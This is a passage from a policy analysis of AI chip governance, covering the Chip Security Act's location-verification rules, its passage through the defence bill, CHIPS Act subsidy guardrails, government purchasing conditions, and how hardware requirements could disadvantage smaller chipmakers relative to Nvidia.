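Most of the loosening began in 2025. That July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already accepted audits and company certifications as alternatives to location checks by a server. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August, had the one-year deadline but still required every mechanism to permit location verification and made any improvements the study identified compulsory.

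Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, produced the longer deadlines. Rehman also criticises the bill for calling only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to fill the gaps or move incriminating equipment elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at very short notice for this reason. The Commerce Department could write surprise visits into its rules, but the Act would not oblige it to.

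The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail alone. In July 2026 the Chip Security Act was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version along with two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

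Inclusion in the Senate's version did not guarantee that a measure would become law. A year earlier, the Senate had added the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before foreign customers. The House version did not include it, and in December 2025 Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators would probably leave it out. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House also opposed the three new bills.

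By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

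The same day, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. He told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final defence bill, so the details of the Chip Security Act may differ from Huizenga's June text. The Act is not yet law, because both houses still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it.

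### Whether chipmakers could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. He recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

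Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia has since shown that it can do at least part of the job. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

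Nvidia, rather than a government, already makes this a condition of doing business with it. It works best with honest customers, because a dishonest one could unplug some of its chips, sell them and say they were in storage. The software would still help, because an inspector would know which chips had stopped reporting and could ask to see them.

The association's objection also depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Auditors have long counted equipment in warehouses, and they could count chips too. The June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. If chipmakers could show that location checks did not work yet, the department would have to use another method.

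How well a location check works depends on geography, since each millisecond of a round trip allows for about 100 kilometres of distance. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China with any reply within 15 milliseconds. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays could easily push the reply past that limit unless the server were very close to the data centre, so audits may be the better choice in Hanoi.

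CNAS distinguishes between settings where hardly anyone will attack a governance feature, those where the owner may cheat but wants to avoid being caught, and those where the owner attacks it openly. The Chip Security Act mostly concerns the second group, such as a data centre that sells some of its chips to China while claiming to still have them all. Many suspicious failures would risk exposing such an owner, so even an imperfect check is useful. Once the chips are in China, their new owner doesn't need to avoid suspicion and can attack the feature openly. CNAS estimates that preventing this would take years of hardware development.

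The June text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has told critics that the bill forbids kill switches, but the relevant clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require them. An explicit ban would answer Nvidia's objection better.

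The record of chip locations carries a different security risk, because foreign spies would be interested in a list of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it, and a thief could copy the list without access to the chips. The department could reduce this risk by leaving the detailed records with exporters and asking only about chips that failed a check, but investigators would then find it harder to spot a smuggling network that bought from several suppliers.

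Three companies that develop location-tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, support the bill. They wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that better verification would bring larger sales and faster export approvals, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, citing NBC. They acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit. Their support suggests that they expect chipmakers to buy such technology, but it is weaker evidence of how well the technology would work on millions of chips.

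### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Critics of the bill fear that customers who dislike tracking will buy from companies it does not cover. If enough of them did, the bill would reduce American sales and officials would know less about where AI chips are. Customers could not avoid tracking by switching from Nvidia to AMD, so the argument depends mainly on how attractive foreign chips are.

Huawei's chips are not a very attractive alternative for now. FDD Action (2026), a lobby group that supports the bill, quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that he expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Suppose an American chip costs $40,000 and a Huawei chip $10,000. A buyer who refused the American chip would now need five Huawei chips, costing $50,000, to get the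 same computing power, and would pay more for electricity and floor space. At seventeen to one, the chips would cost $170,000. A few governments might think that worthwhile to avoid American tracking, but most commercial customers would not.

Huawei also has few chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that the world outside the United States and China has about 18% of AI compute. If a tenth of that demand moved to Huawei, the company would have to provide nearly 2% of world supply. It shipped only about 3% in late 2025, mostly to customers in China, so it would have to turn away more than half of its existing business.

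This could change as Huawei expands and South Korean or European designers become established. Huizenga's August 2025 draft would have let the Commerce Department extend its rule to foreign chips made with American technology. The June 2026 text instead cites the department's general powers under export law and requires the department to assess foreign competitors every year. The Secretary could waive the requirements after finding that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

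The waiver protects American chipmakers, but it makes the condition less dependable as competition grows. If foreign chips became good enough to attract many customers, Nvidia could ask the department to drop the rule. The department would judge the previous year's sales, so a waiver might come too late to bring back customers that had already moved their software to another company's chips.

China's treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip is the closest thing to a real test of how a foreign government reacts to governance features. When the Chinese internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. No law required the chip to have a location check, so the prospect of one was enough to prompt this response.

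But China had other reasons to discourage purchases, since it was trying to build up Huawei and reduce its dependence on American suppliers. The alleged back doors gave it a convenient argument. Despite the suspicion, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, Faisal notes. Beijing also objects to American chip rules unrelated to tracking. When senators prepared to add the three bills to the defence bill, it denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

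Malaysia or the Gulf states would be a better test, because their data centres can usually buy American chips and their governments have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to promote. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds may soon produce some evidence. If those companies start ordering from suppliers that don't track their chips, the critics' case will be much stronger.

Supporters expect verification to increase exports. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news report, describes their claim that American companies could sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fearing that the chips would end up in China. This is plausible, since officials who would refuse a licence because they expect smugglers to divert 10% of the chips might grant it if tracking cut that to 1%.

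The Act does not guarantee that chips with security mechanisms will be easier to export. Huizenga's August 2025 draft told the Commerce Department to develop incentives for stronger mechanisms, including faster licensing for chips that had them. The June 2026 text still calls for incentives but no longer mentions faster licensing. It also calls for the department to recommend ways of relaxing export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but the department could recommend nothing. An advance export market commitment would guarantee easier export for these chips.

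CBO expects the committee version to increase the number of export licences that the government denies. It did not estimate how many extra licences officials might approve, so its forecast does not cover total exports. The rest of the package also points towards tighter controls. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, however well the chips could report their location. The extra exports remain speculative, as does a large shift of customers to Huawei in most countries.

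Location verification would also fail to detect Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which is one of Congress's concerns. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act separately restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

### Chips that stay in the United States

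The June text expressly exempts chips in the United States. This greatly reduces its coverage, because Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute is there. To find the coverage of an export rule, each supplier's share has to be multiplied by the fraction of its compute that it exports:

coverage = s₁f₁e₁ + s₂f₂e₂ + s₃f₃e₃ + …

Here, e is the exported fraction, s is still the supplier's share of new compute, and f is still whether its chips carry the feature. If American designers provide 97% of new compute and export a fifth of it, perfect compliance gives coverage of about 19%. Actual coverage would be lower, because cloud companies could use signed statements instead of a hardware feature for many of their overseas chips.

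The 19% may be enough for an official trying to stop smuggling, since it includes the chips sold in the countries that smugglers often use as a route to China. The exemption still leaves a gap, because a smuggler can buy chips in the United States without location checks and ship them out illegally. An export rule misses most of the hardware that matters to an official who wants to know who is training the most powerful AI systems. An American company could train its largest models entirely on chips that the Act does not cover.

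Some proposals would also cover chips sold domestically. CNAS sketches a design in which every high-performance data-centre AI chip, wherever the customer is, has a security module. The module would stop the chip from running without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The registry that Sastry and colleagues describe would also record domestic sales, but would not require any new function in the chip.

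Congress would probably need to pass a new law to require location verification domestically, because the Chip Security Act relies on export powers. American cloud companies would have more reason to fight that law than an export rule, since most of their chips are in the United States. The engineering might be easier than the politics, because a designer that builds location verification into its firmware for export has little reason to maintain a second version for domestic customers. Chips sold in the United States could therefore contain the same function, but switched off.

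CNAS sees an advantage in installing governance features before anyone needs them, because governments could then respond quickly to a new danger. But a customer in Virginia might distrust a chip because it contains such an unused function.

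## Governance features as a condition of subsidies and public purchasing

The Chip Security Act would exempt chips that stay in the United States, where most AI compute is. A government that could not pass a law covering those chips could instead offer a chipmaker a grant or a large order on condition that the chips carry a governance feature. A company that dislikes the condition can turn down the money, so it has less reason to fight the policy.

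### The bargain in the CHIPS Act

The United States has already used chip subsidies to restrict companies' factories in China. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip facilities in the United States, and $11 billion for research and development. Some members of Congress feared that companies would use the money they saved at home to expand in China, so the Act limits what recipients may do there.

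Ebrahimi (2023), in *China CHIPS Act Guardrails*, describes the result as "money for national-security compliance". Industries as varied as software and medical technology opposed a broader bill to screen American investment in China, and its sponsors had to leave it out of the Act. But no chip manufacturer openly rejected the limits on subsidy recipients. A company that expected a $1 billion grant and $600 million in lost business from the limits could accept them and still expect to gain $400 million.

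The bargain also worked with foreign companies. TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers could receive American subsidies if they accepted stricter limits than their own governments imposed, so American diplomats did not first have to persuade Taiwan and South Korea to change their laws.

Officials call the limits "guardrails". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme within the Commerce Department, details them in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). For ten years after an award, a recipient may not significantly expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An existing factory there may add enough space to raise its capacity by up to 5%, or 10% if it makes older types of chip.

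NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule explains that any new factory counts as an expansion. Factories that make older chips are an exception if customers in the host country use at least 85% of the output by value. Recipients also may not do joint research on sensitive technology with Chinese companies or certain other foreign organisations, or license it to them. These limits can be stricter than export controls, so a recipient could break its contract by sharing technology that export law allows it to share.

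If a recipient breaks the limits, the Commerce Department can demand back at most the full award, whereas breaking export control law can lead to prison. Suppose a start-up received $75 million on condition that its chips had a location check, and later found that the check was costing it $200 million in sales. It could drop the check, return the grant and be better off. Repayment would deter a challenger least once it had grown large, which is when officials would most want its chips to have the feature.

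### How companies changed the rule

NIST published a draft of the rule in March 2023 and received 27 comments, mostly from companies and trade associations. It accepted some of their requests and refused others.

| What companies asked for | What NIST decided |
|---|---|
| Measure expansion by factory space, so that routine equipment upgrades don't count | Accepted |
| Exempt patent licences and work on international technical standards | Accepted |
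| Raise the $100,000 threshold for a "significant transaction" | Removed it and left the definition to each contract |
| Raise the 5% limit for existing factories | Refused |
| Raise the 10% limit for older chips to 15% or 25% | Refused |
| Lower the 85% threshold for serving the local market | Refused |
| Judge the market served by where the company first ships its chips | Refused |

Ebrahimi (2023) finds in *CHIPS China Guardrails* that officials mostly gave way where a restriction would have cost companies a lot and done little for security. They refused requests that went against the purpose of the CHIPS Act. For example, NIST rejected requests from TSMC and a South Korean trade association to limit the ban on joint research to companies already on American export blacklists.

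NIST preferred to measure factory space because it is easy to monitor and does not rise and fall with demand, but a company can still increase output by putting better machines in the same space. Officials writing a condition about governance features would face a similar trade-off. They could easily check that a chip contained a security circuit, but it would be much harder to check that the circuit could withstand tampering by a skilled smuggler.

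The argument over the 85% threshold resembles the later one over location verification. Companies said that tracing each chip to its final user was difficult or impossible because they sold to device makers and distributors, who sold the chips on. NIST acknowledged that recipients might have to build new tracking systems but said they were capable of doing so. A subsidy contract can therefore already require a chipmaker to find out which country its chips end up in. However, the requirement applies only to recipients that use the exception for older chips, and they can meet it with commercial records rather than a function in the chip.

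It is too early to say how well recipients are complying with the conditions of their grants. *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 24 companies. The department had paid out $13.1 billion of it by April 2026. Recipients had completed every required milestone on time, though some milestones had fallen behind the expected schedule. The milestones cover construction, equipment and production, so they reveal little about recipients' business in China. No company appears to have had to repay a grant for breaking the guardrails, but Intel's ten-year restrictions, for example, run until late 2034.

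### Shares in return for grants

In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would take a 9.9% stake in the company for $8.9 billion. Intel had already won this money as grants. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS Act funding and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips to the US military and intelligence agencies.

The stake in Intel gives the government little formal influence. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it has to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. This discourages Intel from selling the foundry but doesn't affect what goes into its chips.

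Informal pressure may matter more. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) relays a *WIRED* report on documents from a shareholder lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and advised it to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

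An administration that can persuade a company to give it a tenth of its shares could probably also persuade that company to add a location check. But private pressure produces no public standard for other companies to meet, and it may stop when the president changes. The remark about customers should also worry competition authorities, because a government that owns part of Intel has a reason to steer chip designers towards Intel's foundry and away from rival foundries.

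The government gave up most of its conditions in the deal. Tech Monitor reported that some payments under the original award depended on Intel winning outside customers for its foundry, and that Intel had to spend at least $35 billion on American research between 2024 and 2028. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that the amended contract removed the milestones, the profit-sharing, most workforce rules and the section on reporting. The guardrails and the threat of repayment remained because the Act requires them.

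GAO found that the department had amended the awards of 14 companies and now considers whether a company will offer shares when deciding how much to pay. A governance feature required only by contract could be removed in the same way. Officials could not trade it away so easily if Congress wrote it into law.

### Factories get the money, but designers choose the features

GAO classes 33 of the 49 CHIPS Act projects as chip manufacturing, 11 as materials production and nine as assembly, testing and packaging, with some projects in more than one group. None of the groups is chip design. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD own no factories, so they had little to gain from the main programme and, as Ebrahimi noted, did not object to the guardrails. They would have far more reason to object to a condition that changed their chips, so the calm reception of the guardrails is weak evidence that a governance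 condition would be well received.

Intel both designs and makes chips, so its award could have included a condition on its own AI chips. But there are so few of these chips that Epoch AI leaves Intel out of its count of the main designers. A government would have to do one of three things to reach the other designers through subsidies.

**Funding designers** directly is the simplest approach. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in CHIPS Act research funding, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. One of them, Extropic, would get up to $75 million to develop a chip that uses natural heat fluctuations for AI and other calculations. The stated condition was that the government get a minority stake in each company, as with the funding for quantum computing companies that NIST (2026)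 announced in May. The announcement mentions no governance feature, though the department could still add one before it approves the final awards.

**Binding a foundry's customers** would reach more designers with fewer contracts. A subsidised foundry could promise to make AI chips only if they included a specified security circuit. But designers might move their orders to factories outside the contract. The government could prevent some of this by covering all of the foundry's plants, much as the guardrails cover a recipient's corporate group. It would have to bind competing foundries too. Intel is trying to win customers from TSMC, and if only Intel had to require the circuit, TSMC would become even more dominant. Designers would still control the firmware.

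A government could **pay for the feature itself** without forcing anyone to use it. It could commission a security block, have outsiders test it and let any designer copy it for free. The July awards include up to $34 million for a related technology from OBSIDIA Semiconductors, which is developing equipment to detect counterfeit and malicious components. The equipment could help a buyer check where a component came from, but not where a finished AI chip is now. A free design would remove much of the cost of developing a governance feature, but not a designer's fear that customers would dislike it.

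As of early December 2026, no government appears to have made a governance feature a condition of a chip subsidy. Britain could have set such a condition when it agreed to be the first customer for several AI chip start-ups, but there is no sign that it did.

### Proposals for research, pilots and purchasing

The 2024 CNAS report recommends that NIST lead an interagency working group to get governance features into all export-controlled AI chips for data centres. CNAS would also have NIST arrange funding for work that can be done outside the big chip companies. For example, university and commercial security laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures, while NIST wrote technical standards and published sample designs for the whole industry. CNAS expects the companies that sell the chips to do most of the development, so it would also offer them export access.

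NIST is now in a worse position to take this on. According to GAO, the Commerce Department has cancelled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion in research awards that Congress funded, including the award for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a partnership between government and industry that the law requires. The department's plan to re-establish the centre lacks detail, and it has not renewed the committee through which industry was supposed to advise on research. But the cancellations may have freed money for new projects. The department's current call for proposals (NIST, 2026) is open to companies and covers standards development, so a company could apply for money to develop a standard for location verification.

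*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that persuading chipmakers to adopt governance features is harder than building them. It recommends publicly funded pilots, starting with chipmakers that volunteer to put the features in their next generation of chips. Independent auditors would publish their findings. In poorer countries, development banks could help pay for the chips in public services such as health care and education, and regional bodies such as the African Union could run the checks so that buyers would not have to rely on a foreign government.

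A pilot could settle practical questions such as how often honest owners fail a location check and how much the check slows a chip. It would provide less evidence about smuggling, because a health ministry that volunteers for a trial is unlikely to try to defeat the check on its own chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that government agencies buying chips for high-security work require tamper protection and remote attestation, as long as this does not seriously hamper their purchases. It also suggests adding both features to security standards for data centres, such as those of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. High-security buyers are a sensible place to start because they would want some of these features anyway.

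The proposal identifies a lack of standards as the bottleneck in many cases. For instance, no existing standard describes tamper protection suitable for AI chips. Without one, a purchasing officer could ask for a "secure" chip, but each seller would decide what that meant. NIST would probably have to write a standard before federal agencies could require such protection in the chips they buy.

### Legal limits

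Congress wrote the limits on China into the CHIPS Act but did not include location verification or remote attestation, so the Commerce Department would have to require them through its general power to negotiate awards. That power is fairly broad, and the department used a flexible type of contract for Intel's award. But companies questioned its authority even over details of the limits on China. The draft rule applied a ten-year term to the limits on joint research, although Congress had set that term only for the limits on factories. NIST dropped the uniform term and left the length to each award.

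The shareholder lawsuit over the Intel deal could further limit the department's freedom. In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), Laura Taylor-Kale, a former US assistant secretary of defence, points out that Congress has given only a few agencies the power to take shares in companies. She calls the wider use of this power potentially illegal and wants Congress to set clear rules for it. Intel's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the board did negotiate and won better terms. A hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

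If the government lost, officials would probably become more cautious about any condition that Congress had not listed. A governance feature would still be easier to defend than the Intel stake if officials announced it before companies applied, because no company would have to accept a new demand to receive money it had already been awarded.

In the European Union, a governance condition would not exempt a grant from state aid rules. A government could argue that the feature served public security, but it would still have to show that the grant did not distort competition more than necessary.

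World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imports. A grant that required a working location check would therefore be safer from legal challenge than one that required an American-made security circuit. Other countries can also challenge ordinary subsidies that harm their industries. Global Trade Alert (2026), which monitors trade policy, classes all seven of the July awards as "likely harmful", and a governance condition would not change that classification.

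### Which chips public money could reach

The CHIPS Act guardrails bind only companies that have signed a contract under the Act, and governance conditions on grants would have the same weakness. Companies also find it easy to support conditions that don't burden them. SkyWater, for example, makes chips only in the United States and wanted stricter limits on China.

Nvidia does not need a grant. It paid at least $17 billion for the Groq deal, more than twice Intel's entire CHIPS Act award. The companies most likely to accept a subsidy that requires governance features are challengers short of money. If AMD and a few start-ups accepted one, the share of AI chips with those features would rise by only about five percentage points, based on their recent market share. Nvidia could then sell chips without the features to customers who objected to them, so the subsidy might hold back the companies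 it was meant to help.

Purchasing conditions are more likely to affect Nvidia, because it wants to sell to governments, but the orders would have to be large. To buy a tenth of the GB200-generation chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, a government would have had to spend $10 billion to $13 billion, roughly the whole research budget of the CHIPS Act. Britain's recent contracts with AI chip start-ups are worth a small fraction of that.

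A small order can still change a design if other customers don't mind the feature. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of one generation of chips, half of it profit, and the government buys 1% of them. Those sales bring in $250 million of profit, enough to justify spending $200 million on a feature the government insists on. But if the feature drives away 1% of the other customers' business, the company loses about $248 million more in profit and would do better to refuse the order. To avoid that loss, it would probably offer the feature only on the government's chips, or switch it off for everyone else. Coverage would then rise by no more than the government's purchases.

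Certification rules for data centres could affect more chips than rules for direct government purchases. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the US government, and they own much of the world's AI compute. If they needed chips with remote attestation to keep that business, they could use their buying power to demand it from Nvidia and AMD. Google and Amazon would also have to build it into their own chips.

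The effect would depend on how much of a company's equipment the certificate covered. Some cloud companies keep separate data centres for government customers. If only those had to meet the standard, a company could fill them with certified chips and train its largest AI models elsewhere.

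## Whether hardware requirements shut out smaller chipmakers

A chipmaker must pay most of the cost of a governance feature before it sells any chips with it. Nvidia can spread that cost over millions of chips, but a start-up cannot. A rule on exports, grants or government purchases that treats all chipmakers alike could therefore strengthen Nvidia, the company that most worries competition authorities.

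### How a fixed cost favours the largest firm

Engineers have to design the security circuit and its firmware, an independent laboratory has to test them, and someone has to run the servers that check on chips in use. This work costs about the same for fifty thousand chips as for a million. A few other costs grow with sales, such as writing a secret key into each chip and following up on failed checks.

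cost per chip = fixed cost ÷ number of chips + extra cost of each chip

Suppose the fixed cost is $200 million and each chip adds $20.

| | Large chipmaker | Small chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Fixed cost per chip | $40 | $4,000 |
| Extra cost of each chip | $20 | $20 |
| Total per chip | $60 | $4,020 |
| Share of a $40,000 price | 0.15% | About 10% |

The small chipmaker probably couldn't add $4,020 to its price, because buyers would compare its chip with the large company's. The cost matters most when investors decide whether to fund the company. Suppose a start-up expects to earn $10,000 on each chip after manufacturing costs, or $500 million in total, and has to spend $400 million on design and software. The requirement would turn its $100 million profit into a loss of about $100 million, so investors would probably stay away. Chip prices might not change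 at first, but the large company would have one fewer competitor.

The $200 million figure is made up, and no chipmaker appears to have published what a governance feature costs to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists cost and development time among the challenges that need more study. The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate for the Chip Security Act covers the government's work, not the chipmakers'. CNAS estimates that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years. As a rough guess, if 100 engineers worked on it for that long and each cost $400,000 a year, development would cost between $60 million and $160 million before any testing.

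A simple location check in firmware could cost far less. If it cost $5 million, the small chipmaker's fixed cost would be $100 per chip, which few investors would worry about. A rule that demands strong tamper protection would therefore threaten small companies much more than one that accepts a basic check.

Delays can hurt a start-up as much as costs do. If a laboratory takes six months to certify a start-up's only chip, the company has nothing to sell in the meantime, while Nvidia can keep selling its previous generation. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that chips and the networks connecting them vary a lot, so a feature designed around Nvidia's products may need extra work to fit an unusual chip.

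### What happened under other rules

The best-known economic analysis of this problem is about privacy law. In *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015), James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker use a mathematical model to study a rule that makes companies ask users for consent before collecting their data. Each consent takes the user a little effort. A company with many services needs to ask only once, but someone who prefers several specialised companies has to give consent to each of them. Some users therefore stay with the large company even when a specialist offers something better. The effect is worst for free services, because a small company cannot win users back by cutting its price.

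Data centres could face a similar choice. An operator that already uses Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to track its chips might have to install and learn another tool before buying from a start-up, whether it ordered a hundred chips or ten thousand. But the start-up could offer a discount, and a large buyer could spread the effort over more chips, so the effect should be weaker than in the model.

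The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was a real-world test of whether regulation favours large suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

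Websites may have dropped small suppliers because they feared getting into trouble for a supplier's mistakes. If cloud companies risked losing access to new chips whenever a location check failed, they could react similarly and prefer a check that had already worked on millions of chips. Any shift towards Nvidia would probably be slower than the one towards Google, and slower to reverse, because a data centre keeps its chips for years while a website can remove a supplier's code in an afternoon.

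Another GDPR study applies less well to chipmakers. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small cost can make their developers give up. An AI chip start-up that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars will not close because of a small legal bill, but it might if the engineering costs are large.

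Mid-sized companies can bear a heavier compliance burden than the smallest ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, estimates the share of their wage bill that American employers spend on complying with rules of all kinds. The share peaks at workplaces with about 500 employees. Exemptions and lighter enforcement could explain why smaller workplaces spend less. Many AI chip start-ups have a few hundred employees, which would put them near the peak. But the finding may not apply to governance features, because the study measures staff time across the whole economy, while most of the cost of such a feature would come from a single engineering project.

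A requirement could also help some small chipmakers. Large customers know Nvidia's products and may distrust the security of an unfamiliar chip. A start-up that could afford the test could show them a certificate from an independent laboratory.

### Who already has the parts

Companies whose chips already have some of the necessary functions would spend less to comply. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of these functions, including remote attestation in some cases. Some companies can also disable particular chip functions remotely.

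Nvidia has a clear lead in AI chips. Its H100 introduced confidential computing to GPUs, which protects a customer's data and code even from the data centre operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted in April 2025 that this protection did not yet work across several GPUs, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. Nvidia also has Fleet Intelligence. AMD could probably catch up, because it has offered confidential computing on its CPUs for years and has engineers who know the subject well.

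Google and Amazon have an advantage because they run their own data centres. CNAS says Google already checks remotely that nobody has compromised its chips there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says Amazon has been working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. Both companies developed these functions to protect themselves and their customers, but an official would need evidence that did not depend on the companies' word.

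Start-ups can buy ready-made security blocks from companies such as Rambus and Synopsys. A block can store keys and check firmware, but the start-up still has to connect it to the rest of the chip, write the supporting software and arrange for somebody to check the chips once they are in use.

Nvidia's head start matters most if the requirement is modest, because Nvidia could comply almost at once while a start-up was still writing software. If a rule required chips to survive an attack in a well-equipped laboratory, Nvidia would also have to do a lot of new work. The start-up would then be less far behind, but complying would cost it much more than under a modest requirement.

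### When the leader's design becomes the rule

Officials with few engineers may find it easiest to copy a system that already works. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence passed government audits while rival tools were unfinished, a rule could require its data format, reporting schedule and method of identifying chips, even without regulatory capture. AMD would then have to fit its chips to a competitor's design, and Nvidia would know about changes to the design before anyone else.

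Patents could make the problem worse. In the 1990s Rambus took part in meetings of JEDEC, an industry body that sets standards for memory chips, without disclosing that it was seeking patents on technology in those standards. It later demanded royalties from memory makers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against Rambus in 2006, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2008, finding that the FTC had not proved harm to competition because JEDEC might have chosen the same technology anyway. In Europe, Rambus agreed in 2009 to cap its royalties. An agency choosing a standard for location verification could avoid a repeat by first making companies disclose their patents and promise licence terms.

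*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) discusses a similar danger in standards for auditing AI systems. A standard that allowed only one auditing program when others worked equally well would discriminate against companies that used the alternatives, and they might face large costs to switch. A chip industry agreement that accepted only Fleet Intelligence could break EU competition law for the same reason. But the law on such agreements binds companies, so it would not help AMD much if the US government put the same requirement in a regulation.

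### Ways to lower the barrier

**Exempting small companies** removes all their costs, but it also creates a supply of chips without the feature. Suppose a rule exempted every company that sold fewer than 50,000 AI chips a year. According to O'Gara and colleagues, leading developers train their systems on more than 100,000 H100s. If an exempt company's chips were each slightly more than twice as powerful as an H100, it could supply one such developer with one year's production. Ten exempt companies could together sell almost 500,000 chips a year, and buyers who wanted to avoid the check would seek them out.

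Officials could limit how many exempt chips each customer may buy, but a customer could order through several shell companies. CNAS estimates that setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take investigators years. The exemption would also discourage growth. In the earlier example, selling the 50,000th chip would cost a start-up $200 million, so it might prefer to stay just below the limit or sell itself to a larger company.

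Performance thresholds exempt slower chips no matter who makes them. This helps companies that make modest chips for cameras or office computers, but a company that wants to take business from Nvidia needs a fast chip, which would not be exempt. Buyers can also combine weaker chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service.

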